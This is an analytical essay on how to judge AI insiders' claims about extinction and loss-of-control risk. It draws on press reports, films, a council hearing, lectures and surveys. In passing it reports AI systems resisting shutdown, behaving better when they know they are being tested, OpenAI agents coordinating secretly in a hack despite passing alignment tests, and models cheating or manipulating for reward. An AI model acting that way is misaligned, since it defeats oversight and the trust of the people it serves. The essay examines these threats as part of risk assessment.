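If a reader found both forecasters equally believable at the start of 2024, the odds favoring the higher forecast would fall from 1:1 to about 0.81:1, and the reader's confidence in it would fall from 50% to about 45%. For an expert who said 4%, the ratio is 0.96 / 0.99, or about 0.97, and the reader's confidence would barely change.

An incident would have been far more informative. The ratio would have been 0.20 / 0.01, or 20 to 1 in favour of the higher forecast, and the reader's confidence in that forecast would have risen to about 95%. When forecasts are about rare disasters, a disaster is much stronger evidence than a quiet year. If both forecasters repeated their numbers every year, it would take 11 quiet years to make the 1% forecaster ten times as believable as the 20% forecaster, and 75 to do the same against the 4% forecaster.

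Edouard Harris, Gladstone's chief technology officer, told Perrigo that people at the companies had compared their work to Russian roulette, in which surviving one pull of the trigger is little evidence that the next will be safe. With one bullet in six chambers, the chance of disaster is about 17%, close to the top of the poll's range.

Asking more experts about the same event does not make their estimates easier to check, because the event has only one outcome. It would help to ask each expert for many smaller predictions, such as whether a model will pass a particular test by a particular month. If an expert's estimates are accurate, events they give a 20% chance should happen about one time in five. Because Gladstone promised confidentiality, outsiders cannot follow an unnamed person's record from year to year.

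### Employees who talked to the press in September 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 set off a wave of reporting from inside the companies. A New York Times article that The Irish Times republished drew on a dozen employees across OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. It attributed its main claims as follows:

| Claim | People it came from |
|---|---|
| Staff met in office channels, encrypted chats and private dinners to organise around AI risks | A dozen employees |
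| Staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gathered to discuss what to do after the Hugging Face hack in July | Nine of them |
| Some staff urged top executives to pause development until it had proper safeguards | Six of them |
| Some staff joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed | Two of them |
| Sam Altman told OpenAI staff that the company would slow down alongside its rivals | Two people who attended the meeting |
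| Companies feared breaking competition law if they agreed among themselves to slow down | Two people with knowledge of the matter |

The six people in the third row were witnesses to something their colleagues did, so the row doesn't show that half of AI company staff want a pause. One of them might personally oppose a pause. The other six interviewees might never have heard about the appeals to executives, or might have confirmed them but asked the reporters not to rely on their word. Survey researchers would also report how many people said no, whereas a reporter stops asking once enough people have confirmed the story.

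The dozen were not a representative sample of the workforce either. A reporter covering efforts to organise will look for people who know about them, and most of those people are likely to be involved or sympathetic. Six witnesses strongly support the claim that some employees urged a pause. More witnesses found this way would make that claim more certain, but would not show what share of employees agreed with them.

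One effort was the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which began as an informal side project to create "stronger safeguards" and help workers jointly hold companies to their safety commitments. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced it on social media two days after Coxon resigned. She acknowledged that other employees might be wondering whether to leave, and encouraged those who stayed to consider how to use their leverage. The coalition shows that some staff were willing to organise, but the article gives no membership figure.

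Other employees spoke under their own names in the same week. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic safety researcher who also took part in *Big Picture AI Safety*, put the chance that AI could "kill all humans" within a decade at more than 10%. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports the same estimate with more context, including the view that Anthropic "is trying its best" but has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Anyone can look up such a post, compare it with the coverage and ask its author what it meant, which isn't possible with statements attributed to "six of the people".

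### How reporters check an unnamed source

A careful reporter first confirms that a source has the job they claim to have. The reporter can ask for a message from a work address, look at a staff badge or contract, or ask another employee they already trust. Many sources make contact through encrypted apps, which protect the sender but don't prove who the sender is. Perrigo's article, for example, includes his Signal details for any employee who wants to share concerns.

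The interviewer then finds out how the source knows. A source who was in the meeting can describe it, but one who heard about it afterwards can only repeat the story, possibly with embellishments. A second source strengthens a claim if the two learned of it separately, but two people who heard the same rumour from the same colleague count as one source.

Documents can settle more questions than recollections can. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on a set of internal messages from Slack, the workplace chat service. Forging such messages is risky because the company can check its own records and expose the forgery. But whoever hands over messages can leave some out, which is one reason reporters usually ask the company to comment before they publish.

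Readers see almost none of this work, only a short description of the source, so its wording matters. "Two people who attended" the meeting are better evidence than "two people with knowledge of the matter", who might have been in the room or might have read a summary. The New York Times reporters noted that Bloomberg had reported Altman's meeting earlier, which supports their account unless both outlets spoke to the same two people.

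Readers also can't check whether a source works on safety or in sales, or has just lost an argument with a manager. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a pattern at technology companies in which idealistic employees speak to the press after meeting obstacles inside the company. Colleagues whose managers listened have less reason to call a journalist.

It sometimes remains unclear who leaked information. KJZZ reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026 and accused them of mishandling sensitive information, an explanation they reject. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny being the source of a leak to the press. A journalist who received the leak could confirm or contradict them, but only by revealing information about a source. Employees who fear retaliation depend on journalists to keep such information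 confidential.

### Jasmine Sun's interviews and fieldwork

Most of the press coverage in September 2026 was about employees who were frightened enough to act. Jasmine Sun, a journalist who calls her work an "anthropology of disruption", has tried to describe the wider culture. She goes to parties and conferences in San Francisco and talks at length with researchers at the leading companies, some of them friends or acquaintances and others strangers.

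*Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* (80000_Hours, 2026) describes how Sun interviews researchers for about an hour each, asking how they expect AI to affect the world and how optimistic they are. The conversations are off the record, which strictly means that a journalist may not publish what the person said, although many people use the phrase more loosely. Sun describes some of the remarks without identifying the speakers. Other remarks come from events under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard as long as they do not reveal who said it.

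Her one standard question is what advice the researcher would give an ordinary 17-year-old who gets Bs at school and does not think much about AI. Almost everyone, whatever their politics or their view of AI, told her they had no idea. Most people she knows in the industry expect AI to displace large numbers of workers within a few years.

Sun asks the same question of people who disagree about much else, so their shared answer is more informative than a collection of stray remarks. However, the answer is about jobs, and a researcher can expect mass unemployment while also expecting people to stay firmly in control of AI. Sun also writes "almost everyone" without giving the number of interviews, so readers cannot tell how many exceptions there were.

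Sun found several reasons why people who accept the risks keep building. Many believe that curing diseases and creating abundance would justify hardship along the way. Many think that someone will build superintelligence with or without them, and that they can best influence the outcome from inside a leading company. Some want a financial stake in the future for themselves and their families. An employee with any of these motives could be calm or terrified about losing control, so staying at a company is weak evidence of how large the employee thinks the risk is.

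A few of Sun's contacts did not mind the prospect of people losing control. At a conference workshop, one man told her he was more worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, would still be in charge. He thought superintelligent AI systems would deserve the future more. Another influential person said he was more interested in what AI systems would do with each other in a thousand years than in what would happen to people next year. Sun describes these two as prominent in the AI community and does not identify them as company employees. She does not think the view is common inside the companies.

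Their remarks show a problem with asking people how worried they are. An optimist might be unworried because they think loss of control is unlikely, while the man at the workshop might think it very likely and welcome it. Both would tick "not worried" on a questionnaire. An interviewer who wants to know about risk has to ask separately how likely people think loss of control is and how bad they think it would be.

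Sun also noticed social pressure against sounding afraid. "Doomer", a mocking word for someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe, had become one of the lowest-status labels in Silicon Valley. Accounts of the mood inside the companies can go out of date within months. Sun spoke in June 2026, before the Hugging Face hack. In September, Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies for AI regulation, told the New York Times that people who had feared sounding alarmist were now speaking up. Leahy is a campaigner and was describing other people's feelings, but several employees did speak publicly that week.

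She tries to avoid one-sided reporting by speaking to every group with a stake in the subject, including academics, independent experts and both political parties. Her editors often ask whether alarming claims about AI are just marketing. When groups with different interests agree about a danger, as she says they do about cyberattacks and biological weapons, she thinks hype is a less likely explanation. Comparing their views works best when the groups have their own evidence. It is less useful for checking claims about what happens inside an AI company, because academics and politicians may be repeating what the same few employees told them.

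## Named testimony in films, resignations and hearings

Jasmine Sun's contacts spoke off the record. In September and October 2026, other insiders gave their opinions under their own names, on camera, on social media and before New York's city council. Readers can check a named witness's job and earlier statements, and whether they were in a position to know what they claim. But named witnesses risk more by revealing company secrets, so their testimony tends to contain more opinion and less inside information than a leak.

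### The From Inside films

Palisade Research is a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do and what seems to motivate them. In 2025 it made headlines with tests in which some models tried to stop people from shutting them down, according to Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale*. At the end of September 2026 it released From Inside, a series of filmed interviews with people who work or have worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Palisade recorded 22 interviews and published 12 at launch, according to *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania.

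Two of the participants, Neel Nanda and Mary Phuong, work at Google DeepMind. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe is an alignment research engineer at OpenAI, where he works on getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend. Geoffrey Irving has worked at both companies and is now chief scientist of the nonprofit Resolution. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and runs the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, the scenario that Field's interviewer summarised for participants.

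The only participant from Anthropic in the 12 published films is a former employee, Jeffrey Ladish. The Cognitive Revolution's *All Compute Is Food* introduces him as the executive director of Palisade, the organisation that made the films.

Palisade acknowledges in its FAQ that it approached people through its own contacts, that those who agreed were mostly people with something to say, and that safety teams are overrepresented. It also says that it broadly agrees with Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic three weeks before the films. Field's interviewer at least asked participants to suggest people who might disagree with them. The ten unpublished interviews could make the set look calmer or more alarmed.

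Irving put the chance of human extinction at about one half, comparing it to a coin toss. Nanda put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high". The two estimates may be closer than they look, because Nanda gave a minimum and Irving gave a best guess. Press reports give no timeframe for either estimate, so neither can be tested by a particular date.

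In the passages that reporters quoted, Kokotajlo gave an argument rather than a percentage. He expects superintelligence to be about as powerful as a god. He said nobody knows how to control such a system, so probably nobody would control it. This assumes that developers will build superintelligence before anyone learns how to control it, which researchers who expect slower progress would dispute.

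Nanda said he would leave the industry if he did not believe that his work directly reduced the risks. Ladish said he left his company because AI development needs real government oversight. Phuong told viewers to be suspicious of what she said, since a lab pays her.

Irving was the most critical of the companies' explanation for carrying on, which is often that nobody can slow down unless everybody does. *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters report republished by The Jerusalem Post, quotes him as saying that the companies overplay this and that a company doing something very dangerous should "just slow down". If Irving is right, an employee who stays because "someone else would build it anyway" has a weaker excuse than they think. However, he no longer works at either company, so he does not have to explain to investors what happens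 if a rival keeps going.

Reporters took mostly predictions from the films, along with some observations about working life at the companies. Participants said that the companies celebrate employees who build new models more than those who urge caution. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI policy researcher whom Reuters also quoted, said that before she left in 2024, teams were becoming more isolated from one another and it was getting harder to influence the technology's direction. Colleagues could confirm or dispute these claims, which help explain how a company might ignore a warning but do not establish how likely extinction is.

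### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

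In his most famous claim, Coxon wrote that "the people building AI" sincerely think it could kill everyone before the end of the decade. He also wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. He heard some of these conversations himself, which makes him a useful witness to what particular people said, but he did not say how many people he had heard or who they were.

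Coxon qualifies the claim in the same thread. He wrote that many people at OpenAI have not deeply absorbed what is at stake for civilisation, whereas people at Anthropic understand it well and feel locked in a race. So "the people building AI" cannot mean everyone who builds it. If he is right about OpenAI, a survey there would find many staff who are not especially frightened.

Coxon saw less himself than the phrase "gambling with our lives" suggests. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors. He was worried about what would happen as the pressure grew. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he said in the original interview (Mills, 2026, in *Scoop*). He had worked at Anthropic for only four months, so most of his experience came from OpenAI.

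Researchers once thought of AI systems that recognise when people are testing them as science fiction, but Coxon did say they had become a routine part of his work. This matters for loss of control because a model that knows it is being tested may behave better in the test than elsewhere. Other researchers at the company could check his claim against their own test records.

His complaint that neither company was acting responsibly was about the AI race itself, not any wrongdoing he had seen. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek account of his Wall Street Journal interview, reports that he found Anthropic's safety efforts sincere but had come to believe that no company could develop AGI responsibly without government intervention or an industry-wide slowdown. Someone could accept everything he saw at Anthropic and still reject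 this conclusion, for example because they think a careful company should stay in front.

Coxon also told the Journal that the world was on course for some of the most aggressive scenarios, in which things could be out of control by the end of 2027. He was more hopeful about agreements between American companies, which he thought the Hugging Face attack had made more likely. He said that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on improving what models can do.

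According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, Coxon rejects the label "whistleblower" because he revealed no company secrets. He thinks he said in public what AI researchers discuss privately. This is a fair description of the thread, so outsiders learned much more from him about opinion inside the companies than about what the companies do.

### Hubinger's reply

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, answered the next day in a short post that contains all three kinds of statement. He makes a claim about his colleagues when he writes, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans." His own forecast is a more than 10% chance of that within the next decade. He also describes the state of work he helps to lead, saying that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and is "not clearly on track to" have one.

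The remark about the plan is the most valuable of the three because Hubinger is one of the people who would know. It is also easy to exaggerate. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, writes that Anthropic "is not on a path to finding one", but Hubinger's phrase "not clearly on track" leaves open that Anthropic may find a plan.

Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct, but the two used different dates. Coxon said that colleagues feared extinction by the end of the decade, around 2030, while Hubinger's decade runs to 2036. Someone could put nearly all of the 10% probability after 2030 and still agree with Hubinger. His post therefore confirms that senior staff take extinction seriously, but not that they expect it by 2030. He also did not say whom he meant by "we".

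### Sharma and Turner

Press reports often present resignations as a single series. NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans* says Coxon was not the first to stop work over fears of AI doom. It lists Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, as well as Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic and Alex Turner of Google DeepMind, though that description fits Sharma and Turner poorly.

Sharma worked on safeguards at Anthropic and left in early 2026 to devote himself to poetry, warning that "the world is in peril". In his resignation letter, he described AI as one of a series of connected crises. He also wrote that he had found it hard, in himself and in the organisation, to let values govern actions, but he cited no incident that an investigator could check. He gave no probability of losing control of AI in the letter. Counting him as a researcher who quit because he expected AI to kill everyone would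 attribute to him a claim he did not make.

Turner left Google DeepMind in June 2026 because he feared that people might misuse AI or use it to concentrate power. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, he describes a campaign that began with Google's sale of cloud services to the US Department of Homeland Security and grew into an attempt to stop a military contract. He wanted restrictions on how the Pentagon could use the company's models.

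Turner told the New York City Council that he is also worried about loss of control, but the reason he gave for resigning was the contract. A count of resignations meant to measure fear of losing control should be based on the reason each person gave for leaving.

### The New York City Council hearing

All 51 members of the council met on 5 October 2026 to question insiders and company representatives about AI and to consider ten bills. It was the council's first hearing of its full membership since 2022. Stan (2026) reports in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* that Coxon testified voluntarily and in person, while Kokotajlo and Turner testified remotely under subpoena.

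The US Senate had held a similar hearing in September 2024, with two former researchers from OpenAI and Google among its four witnesses. Hendrix (2024), in *Transcript*, lists only witnesses from outside the companies for that session. In New York, by contrast, the council could question both critics and current staff on the same day.

**Coxon** said it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control to these AIs" on the current path, and that this could end in extinction. He gave no probability for extinction. KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) paraphrases his condition, the current path, as a lack of transparency and safeguards. His estimate would presumably fall if governments and companies changed course.

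He also told the hearing that at the end of his time at Anthropic he had been trying to "automate" himself. He said most code at these companies now comes from AI "and people do not check it that carefully anymore". An auditor could test this by sampling code changes and measuring how long a human reviewer spent on each one. If he is right, staff are already gradually handing over some control.

Kokotajlo testified that the industry was already poor at noticing misalignment and would get much worse at it. Gioino (2026), in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*, quotes him comparing the field to psychology. Developers train these systems without designing their inner workings, so they have to infer what a system is trying to do from its behaviour. A company might therefore believe it had fixed a problem when it had only applied "duct tape that will fall off later".

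Kokotajlo's evidence was the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He said the OpenAI agents involved had reasonable-looking scores on their alignment tests, yet they coordinated in secret, and OpenAI took days to find out. He had left OpenAI two years earlier, so he witnessed none of this and was interpreting what the company had disclosed. He may still be right, and anyone can compare his account with the published reports, but his former job adds little weight to this part of his testimony.

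**Turner** put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three". When Council Speaker Julie Menin asked how to balance AI development against competition with China, he replied that misaligned AI was also an adversary, and that American companies might be building it at home. Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026) takes its title from this answer.

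Turner's first-hand testimony concerned the Pentagon contract. He had sent Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, 25 pages of proposed contract language and oversight measures. Hassabis passed them to two senior policy staff, who, according to Turner, had not finished evaluating them when Google signed. Emails and dates could show whether this is accurate. His account is evidence of how one company handled an internal objection, but it does not bear directly on the one-in-three estimate.

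A few years before giving this estimate, Turner had rejected the usual takeover story in *Big Picture AI Safety*, so he appears to have changed his mind considerably. Because he once argued the other side, he has probably considered the objections and is harder to dismiss as a lifelong pessimist. But the reports of the hearing do not explain what changed his mind, so readers cannot tell whether he saw something at Google DeepMind or was persuaded by public incidents.

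#### The company witnesses

Menin said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to appear only after the council threatened to subpoena them. Meta had confirmed in late September that it would attend. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did not appear despite a subpoena, and Menin plans to go to court over it.

OpenAI sent Morgan Dwyer, its head of policy development and operations. Google sent Alice Friend and Meta sent Shane Cahill, both policy directors. Only Anthropic sent someone from the technical side, Logan Graham, who runs the team that looks for dangerous abilities in its models. All four testified under oath, which gives witnesses a strong reason not to lie about facts but doesn't make their forecasts more accurate.

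Menin asked each of them to quantify the risk of a worst-case catastrophe. Dwyer said she did not know, and that it did not matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". She said OpenAI should not train a model unless it could make an extremely strong case that people could keep the model under control. Menin called the answer "flippant at best" and concluded that none of the four companies could quantify the risk of something cataclysmic.

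Dwyer had a point, because a company that would refuse to go ahead at a 1% risk doesn't need to know whether the risk is 1% or 20% to make that decision. Menin's question was also vague, since it didn't specify the catastrophe or the deadline. But a legislator needs some idea of the size of the danger to decide how much disruption to accept for the sake of safety, and a company's estimate would show what it believes about the risk when it decides to train the next model.

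Her standard is more useful than the number would have been, because people can check whether it has been met. The council could ask OpenAI for the "extremely strong case" it made before it trained its latest model, then ask outsiders whether that case is sound. Given Kokotajlo's testimony, they could first check whether the case relies on good test scores, which are not enough if developers cannot reliably detect misalignment.

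Hubinger of Anthropic and Nanda of Google DeepMind have both published their opinions, so the missing numbers do not show that people at these companies have none. They spoke for themselves, while the four witnesses represented their employers.

### Christiano's lectures

Paul Christiano gave the fullest explanation of what his number means and how little supports it. From 2017 to 2021 he worked at OpenAI, where he helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. He later led safety at CAISI and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on the committee that governs safety and security at OpenAI. He gave the 2026 Hinton Lectures in a personal capacity.

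In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) defines an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and control what happens on Earth, as humans do today. Anyone who tried to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but a takeover in which everyone survived would still count, because people would no longer decide their own future.

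He thinks the chance of a takeover would be something like a coin flip if developers built AI in the quickest and easiest way they could. He expects the world to be more careful and hopes the real chance is much lower, but he still calls it exceptionally high under realistic policies, without giving a number.

The condition makes a large difference. The overall chance of a takeover is an average over the ways development might go:

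P(takeover) = P(fastest path) × 0.5 + P(other paths) × r

Here r is the chance of a takeover on the other paths. Suppose someone accepts a 50% chance of a takeover on the fastest path, puts the chance of that path at 30% and sets r at 20%. The overall chance of a takeover is then 0.15 + 0.14, or 29%. With r at 5%, it is about 19%. Christiano chose neither value for r, and his words "exceptionally high" probably rule out a very small one.

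Rob Wiblin, the podcast host who introduces the lectures, already loosens the condition. He describes the risk as perhaps 50% without significant additional precautions, then urges listeners to help drive it "down from 50%". A listener could easily think that Christiano puts the odds of a takeover at even whatever anyone does.

Christiano also says that no quantitative model produces his number and that there is no set of similar past events to compare with, so it is an opinion. This partly defends Dwyer's "I don't know", although Christiano still gave an opinion and explained it.

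His argument starts with training, which rewards high scores. He thinks this produces models that want high scores and sometimes cheat, lie or manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, a model may learn to cheat more cleverly. In his view, the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt but lacked two important escalations, because the agents did not treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely.

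Much depends on how hard those last two steps are. If a model will remove anything that keeps it from getting a high score, it could come to treat people as obstacles once it is capable enough. But if current agents mostly exploit badly designed tests, companies may be able to fix the tests. Christiano believes that no available fix is reliable yet, and that AI could soon be able to win a conflict because automated AI research will speed up progress.

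His evidence comes largely from published incidents and experiments, so listeners can evaluate it without relying on his position at OpenAI. He predicts a high risk of takeover within three years and a meaningful risk within six to twelve months. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that he had already warned in September of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

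### Comparing the estimates

A headline writer could describe Irving, Coxon and Christiano as three experts who give humanity even odds. They gave estimates of three different things:

| Witness | Estimate | Event | Deadline | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irving | About 50% | Human extinction | None reported | None reported |
| Nanda | At least 10% | Human extinction caused by AI | None reported | None reported |
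| Hubinger | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | None stated |
| Coxon | More than 50% | People lose control of AI | None stated | The current path continues |
| Turner | About 33% | AI takeover | None reported | None reported |
| Christiano | About 50% | AI takeover | None for this figure | Developers take the fastest and easiest path |

Estimates that look far apart can come from the same view. If Turner believed that half of all takeovers would end in extinction, his one-in-three chance of a takeover would imply about a 17% chance of extinction by that route, which is consistent with Nanda's "at least 10%". Irving's view is more extreme than Turner's, because a 50% chance of extinction would require at least a 50% chance of takeover if AI could cause extinction only by taking over.

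Averaging the column of estimates would therefore give a meaningless number. To compare the witnesses, an interviewer would have to ask them all about the same event, with the same deadline and policy assumption.

### Insiders who are less alarmed

Yann LeCun built Meta's AI research lab and was the company's chief AI scientist until he left to start his own firm. He has argued for years that large language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of text, will not lead to human-level intelligence. If he is right, the systems people fear are more than a few training runs away, and engineers have time to design safer ones.

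LeCun bases his case partly on a comparison of the data that children and language models learn from. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he estimates that the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second. That comes to roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, about as much as the text used to train a very large language model. A person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read that text. The child has learned how objects move and what happens when you push them. LeCun concludes that intelligence depends on a model of the physical world that text alone cannot supply.

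He has also argued that mistakes accumulate. If a model has a probability e of going wrong at each step, and the mistakes are independent and permanent, the chance that an answer of n steps is still right is:

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each step has a one in a thousand chance of error and mistakes are never corrected, a 1,000-step answer has about a 37% chance of being right. Long independent projects would then be hopeless. Models can notice and correct mistakes, though, so this assumption is too harsh. The argument also fits badly with the Hugging Face attack, in which about 700 agents took part in a coordinated operation without failing after a few steps.

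LeCun also thinks, independently of these limits, that people wrongly assume intelligence brings a desire to dominate. He argues that humans compete for status because they evolved as a social species, and that the cleverest people often do not want power. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed machines that plan their actions to satisfy objectives, some of which their designers fix. In his view, such a machine would have no reason to escape unless its designers gave it one.

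Christiano would answer that a model could seek power without anyone giving it a desire for power. Training it to get a high score may be enough, if people are in the way. LeCun could reply that this is a flaw of reinforcement learning and a reason to build something else. They could both be right, and the danger would then depend on whether companies change their methods before the current ones produce systems nobody can stop. The largest companies are still scaling up the methods LeCun criticises.

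Andrej Karpathy helped found OpenAI and later led the AI team behind Tesla's driver assistance. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he estimated that AGI was about a decade away. He said AI agents could not learn continuously from experience and were still poor at operating computers. He thought these problems were solvable but would take years of ordinary work.

Karpathy's experience with self-driving cars taught him to distrust impressive demonstrations. A system that works 90% of the time makes a good demo. Getting from 90% to 99% takes a great deal of work, and he found that each further "nine" takes about the same amount. He expects software to follow the same pattern wherever mistakes have serious consequences. This is a strong argument against assuming that companies will soon hand over important jobs to AI. It is less reassuring about attacks, because an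 agent that breaks into systems needs to succeed only once, even if most of its attempts fail.

Karpathy also doubted that automated AI research would cause an abrupt change. Programmers have used compilers and search engines to build better software for decades, and he regards AI tools as a continuation of this. But he still expected people to gradually lose their understanding of increasingly autonomous systems and some of their control over them.

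He gave the interview nine months before the Hugging Face attack, and AI agents have improved a great deal since. His ten-year estimate depends partly on what agents could do in October 2025, though his argument about reliability does not.

The current employees who testified in New York told the council that their systems were already improving people's lives and that safety was a priority. Graham welcomed "smart regulation" and said that getting AI wrong would have real consequences. Friend argued for a comprehensive federal framework and added that anything illegal without AI remains illegal with it. Existing law can punish a company whose model commits fraud or breaks into a hospital's computers, and the threat of punishment gives companies a reason to be careful. That threat is much less effective against a permanent loss of control, because courts might be unable to enforce a judgment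 afterward.

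## Counting concerned staff through questionnaires and open letters

After Jacob Coxon resigned, an Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying," according to The Irish Times. In November, Parekh (2026) relayed in *AI* an Axios report that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most capable internal models. Axios had more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates. But an employee whose own team is worried might naturally say "all" or "many" even if other teams are not worried.

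Questionnaires and open letters are two ways to count how many employees share a fear. Researchers can choose exactly what to ask in a questionnaire, but few company staff may answer. An open letter can collect a thousand names in a day, but only if people with different opinions are willing to sign the same text.

### Bensinger's two questions

In an early attempt in May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) put two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied (*“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, 2021). He wrote directly to MIRI's researchers and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Contacts passed the questions on at OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and two university groups (the Future of Humanity Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI). He asked these contacts to include only colleagues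 who researched, or had researched, long-term AI topics, which ruled out most of the people who built the models.

For both questions, respondents estimated how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been". The first question gave the cause as "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research", and the median answer was 20%, with a mean of about 30%. The second gave it as "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended", and the median was 30%, with a mean of about 40%.

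The second question is closer to loss of control but covers much more. One respondent pointed out that a future far better than the present would still count as a failure if it could have been drastically better. Another answered 50% but would have said about 15% on the most plausible narrow reading, so the wording alone more than tripled the estimate.

Some respondents gave very different answers to the two questions because they saw much of the danger in how developers would behave. One put 20% on too little safety research and 90% on AI systems not doing what people wanted, explaining that technical research was necessary but far from sufficient. Another, who answered 26% and 66%, thought that researchers might solve the problem but the company building the AI might apply the solution badly or ignore it.

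Bensinger colour-coded the answers by employer but didn't calculate an average for each. Only 27 of the 44 respondents named their employer. Five worked at MIRI, whose staff tended to give much higher estimates of the risk than the rest, and the other 22 came from OpenAI, Open Philanthropy and the two university groups. Nobody named DeepMind, so either no one there replied or those who did left the box blank. The medians of 20% and 30% therefore mix the answers of company staff with those of academics, grant-makers and MIRI staff, and can't be read as the opinion of AI company researchers.

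Even the response rate of 38% is approximate, because Bensinger's contact at OpenAI posted the link in a Slack channel with 85 members and guessed how many of them fitted the description. Bensinger also warned that people who knew his views might have adjusted their answers to suit him.

Bensinger's most useful result for judging insider testimony concerns his own 2017 estimate that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five organisations, including OpenAI and DeepMind, would give a probability above 10% to a claim much like his first question. Of the 19 respondents who named one of those organisations and worked on safety or strategy, only 11 (58%) did. Bensinger thought the field had partly changed since 2017, but conceded that the result cast doubt on his original claim. He knew these people's work well and still seems to have overestimated how many shared his concern. Coxon could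 be wrong in the same way about what "the people building AI" believe.

### Anonymous questionnaires for company staff

Two years later, Jonas Schuett and colleagues (2023) surveyed AI company staff, academics and members of civil society. They asked which safety practices the companies should follow, rather than asking for probabilities. This avoids much of the trouble with Bensinger's questions, because people can agree that a company should test a model before release without agreeing on what "the value of the future" means. But support for such tests does not measure fear of losing control, because someone might want them only to prevent fraud.

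The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has a questionnaire for staff of six AI companies, with a core part that takes five minutes and an extended part that takes ten. The questions cover whether employees are aware of concerns they could raise, what stops people from speaking up, how concerns are evaluated and which channels exist for disclosing them. Respondents who would rather talk can book an encrypted call.

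Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer. AIWI says it will not rank the companies, which removes one reason for respondents to make their own employer look good. Coventry University's ethics board approved the questionnaire's structure and questions. Ethics approval concerns how a study treats its participants and does not ensure that respondents will be typical of the workforce.

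A questionnaire that collects no names has to keep out people who don't work at the companies. A campaigner could pose as a frightened engineer, or a company's admirer as a contented one. AIWI uses four checks:

- It recruits through particular routes, so the way a respondent arrived gives a first indication of whether they are genuine.
- It looks for odd patterns in how people move through the questionnaire and complete it.
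- It asks trivial questions that only someone working inside these organisations should be able to answer.
- It removes sets of answers that contradict themselves in ways that suggest bad faith.

How well the trivia questions work depends on how many impostors turn up. Suppose 95% of real employees pass, 20% of impostors guess correctly or get help, and one response in ten is fake. The share of fakes among the responses that pass is then:

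(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 2%

If half of all responses were fake, about 17% of those that passed the same trivia questions would still be fake, enough to distort a close result. The questions would also reject one real employee in twenty. Former staff would probably pass, since they know the answers too.

AIWI promises "no metadata collection", but its check on how people complete the questionnaire relies on metadata. AIWI may mean only that it collects nothing that could identify a person, but an employee worried enough to need anonymity might notice the discrepancy and leave the survey.

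AIWI has promised a report on its survey but does not appear to have published it yet. The answers should help show whether staff know where to take a concern and what discourages them from raising it, but the published topics do not include how likely staff think loss of control is. Even if most respondents reported a safety concern, it might be about something else, such as teenagers' use of chatbots.

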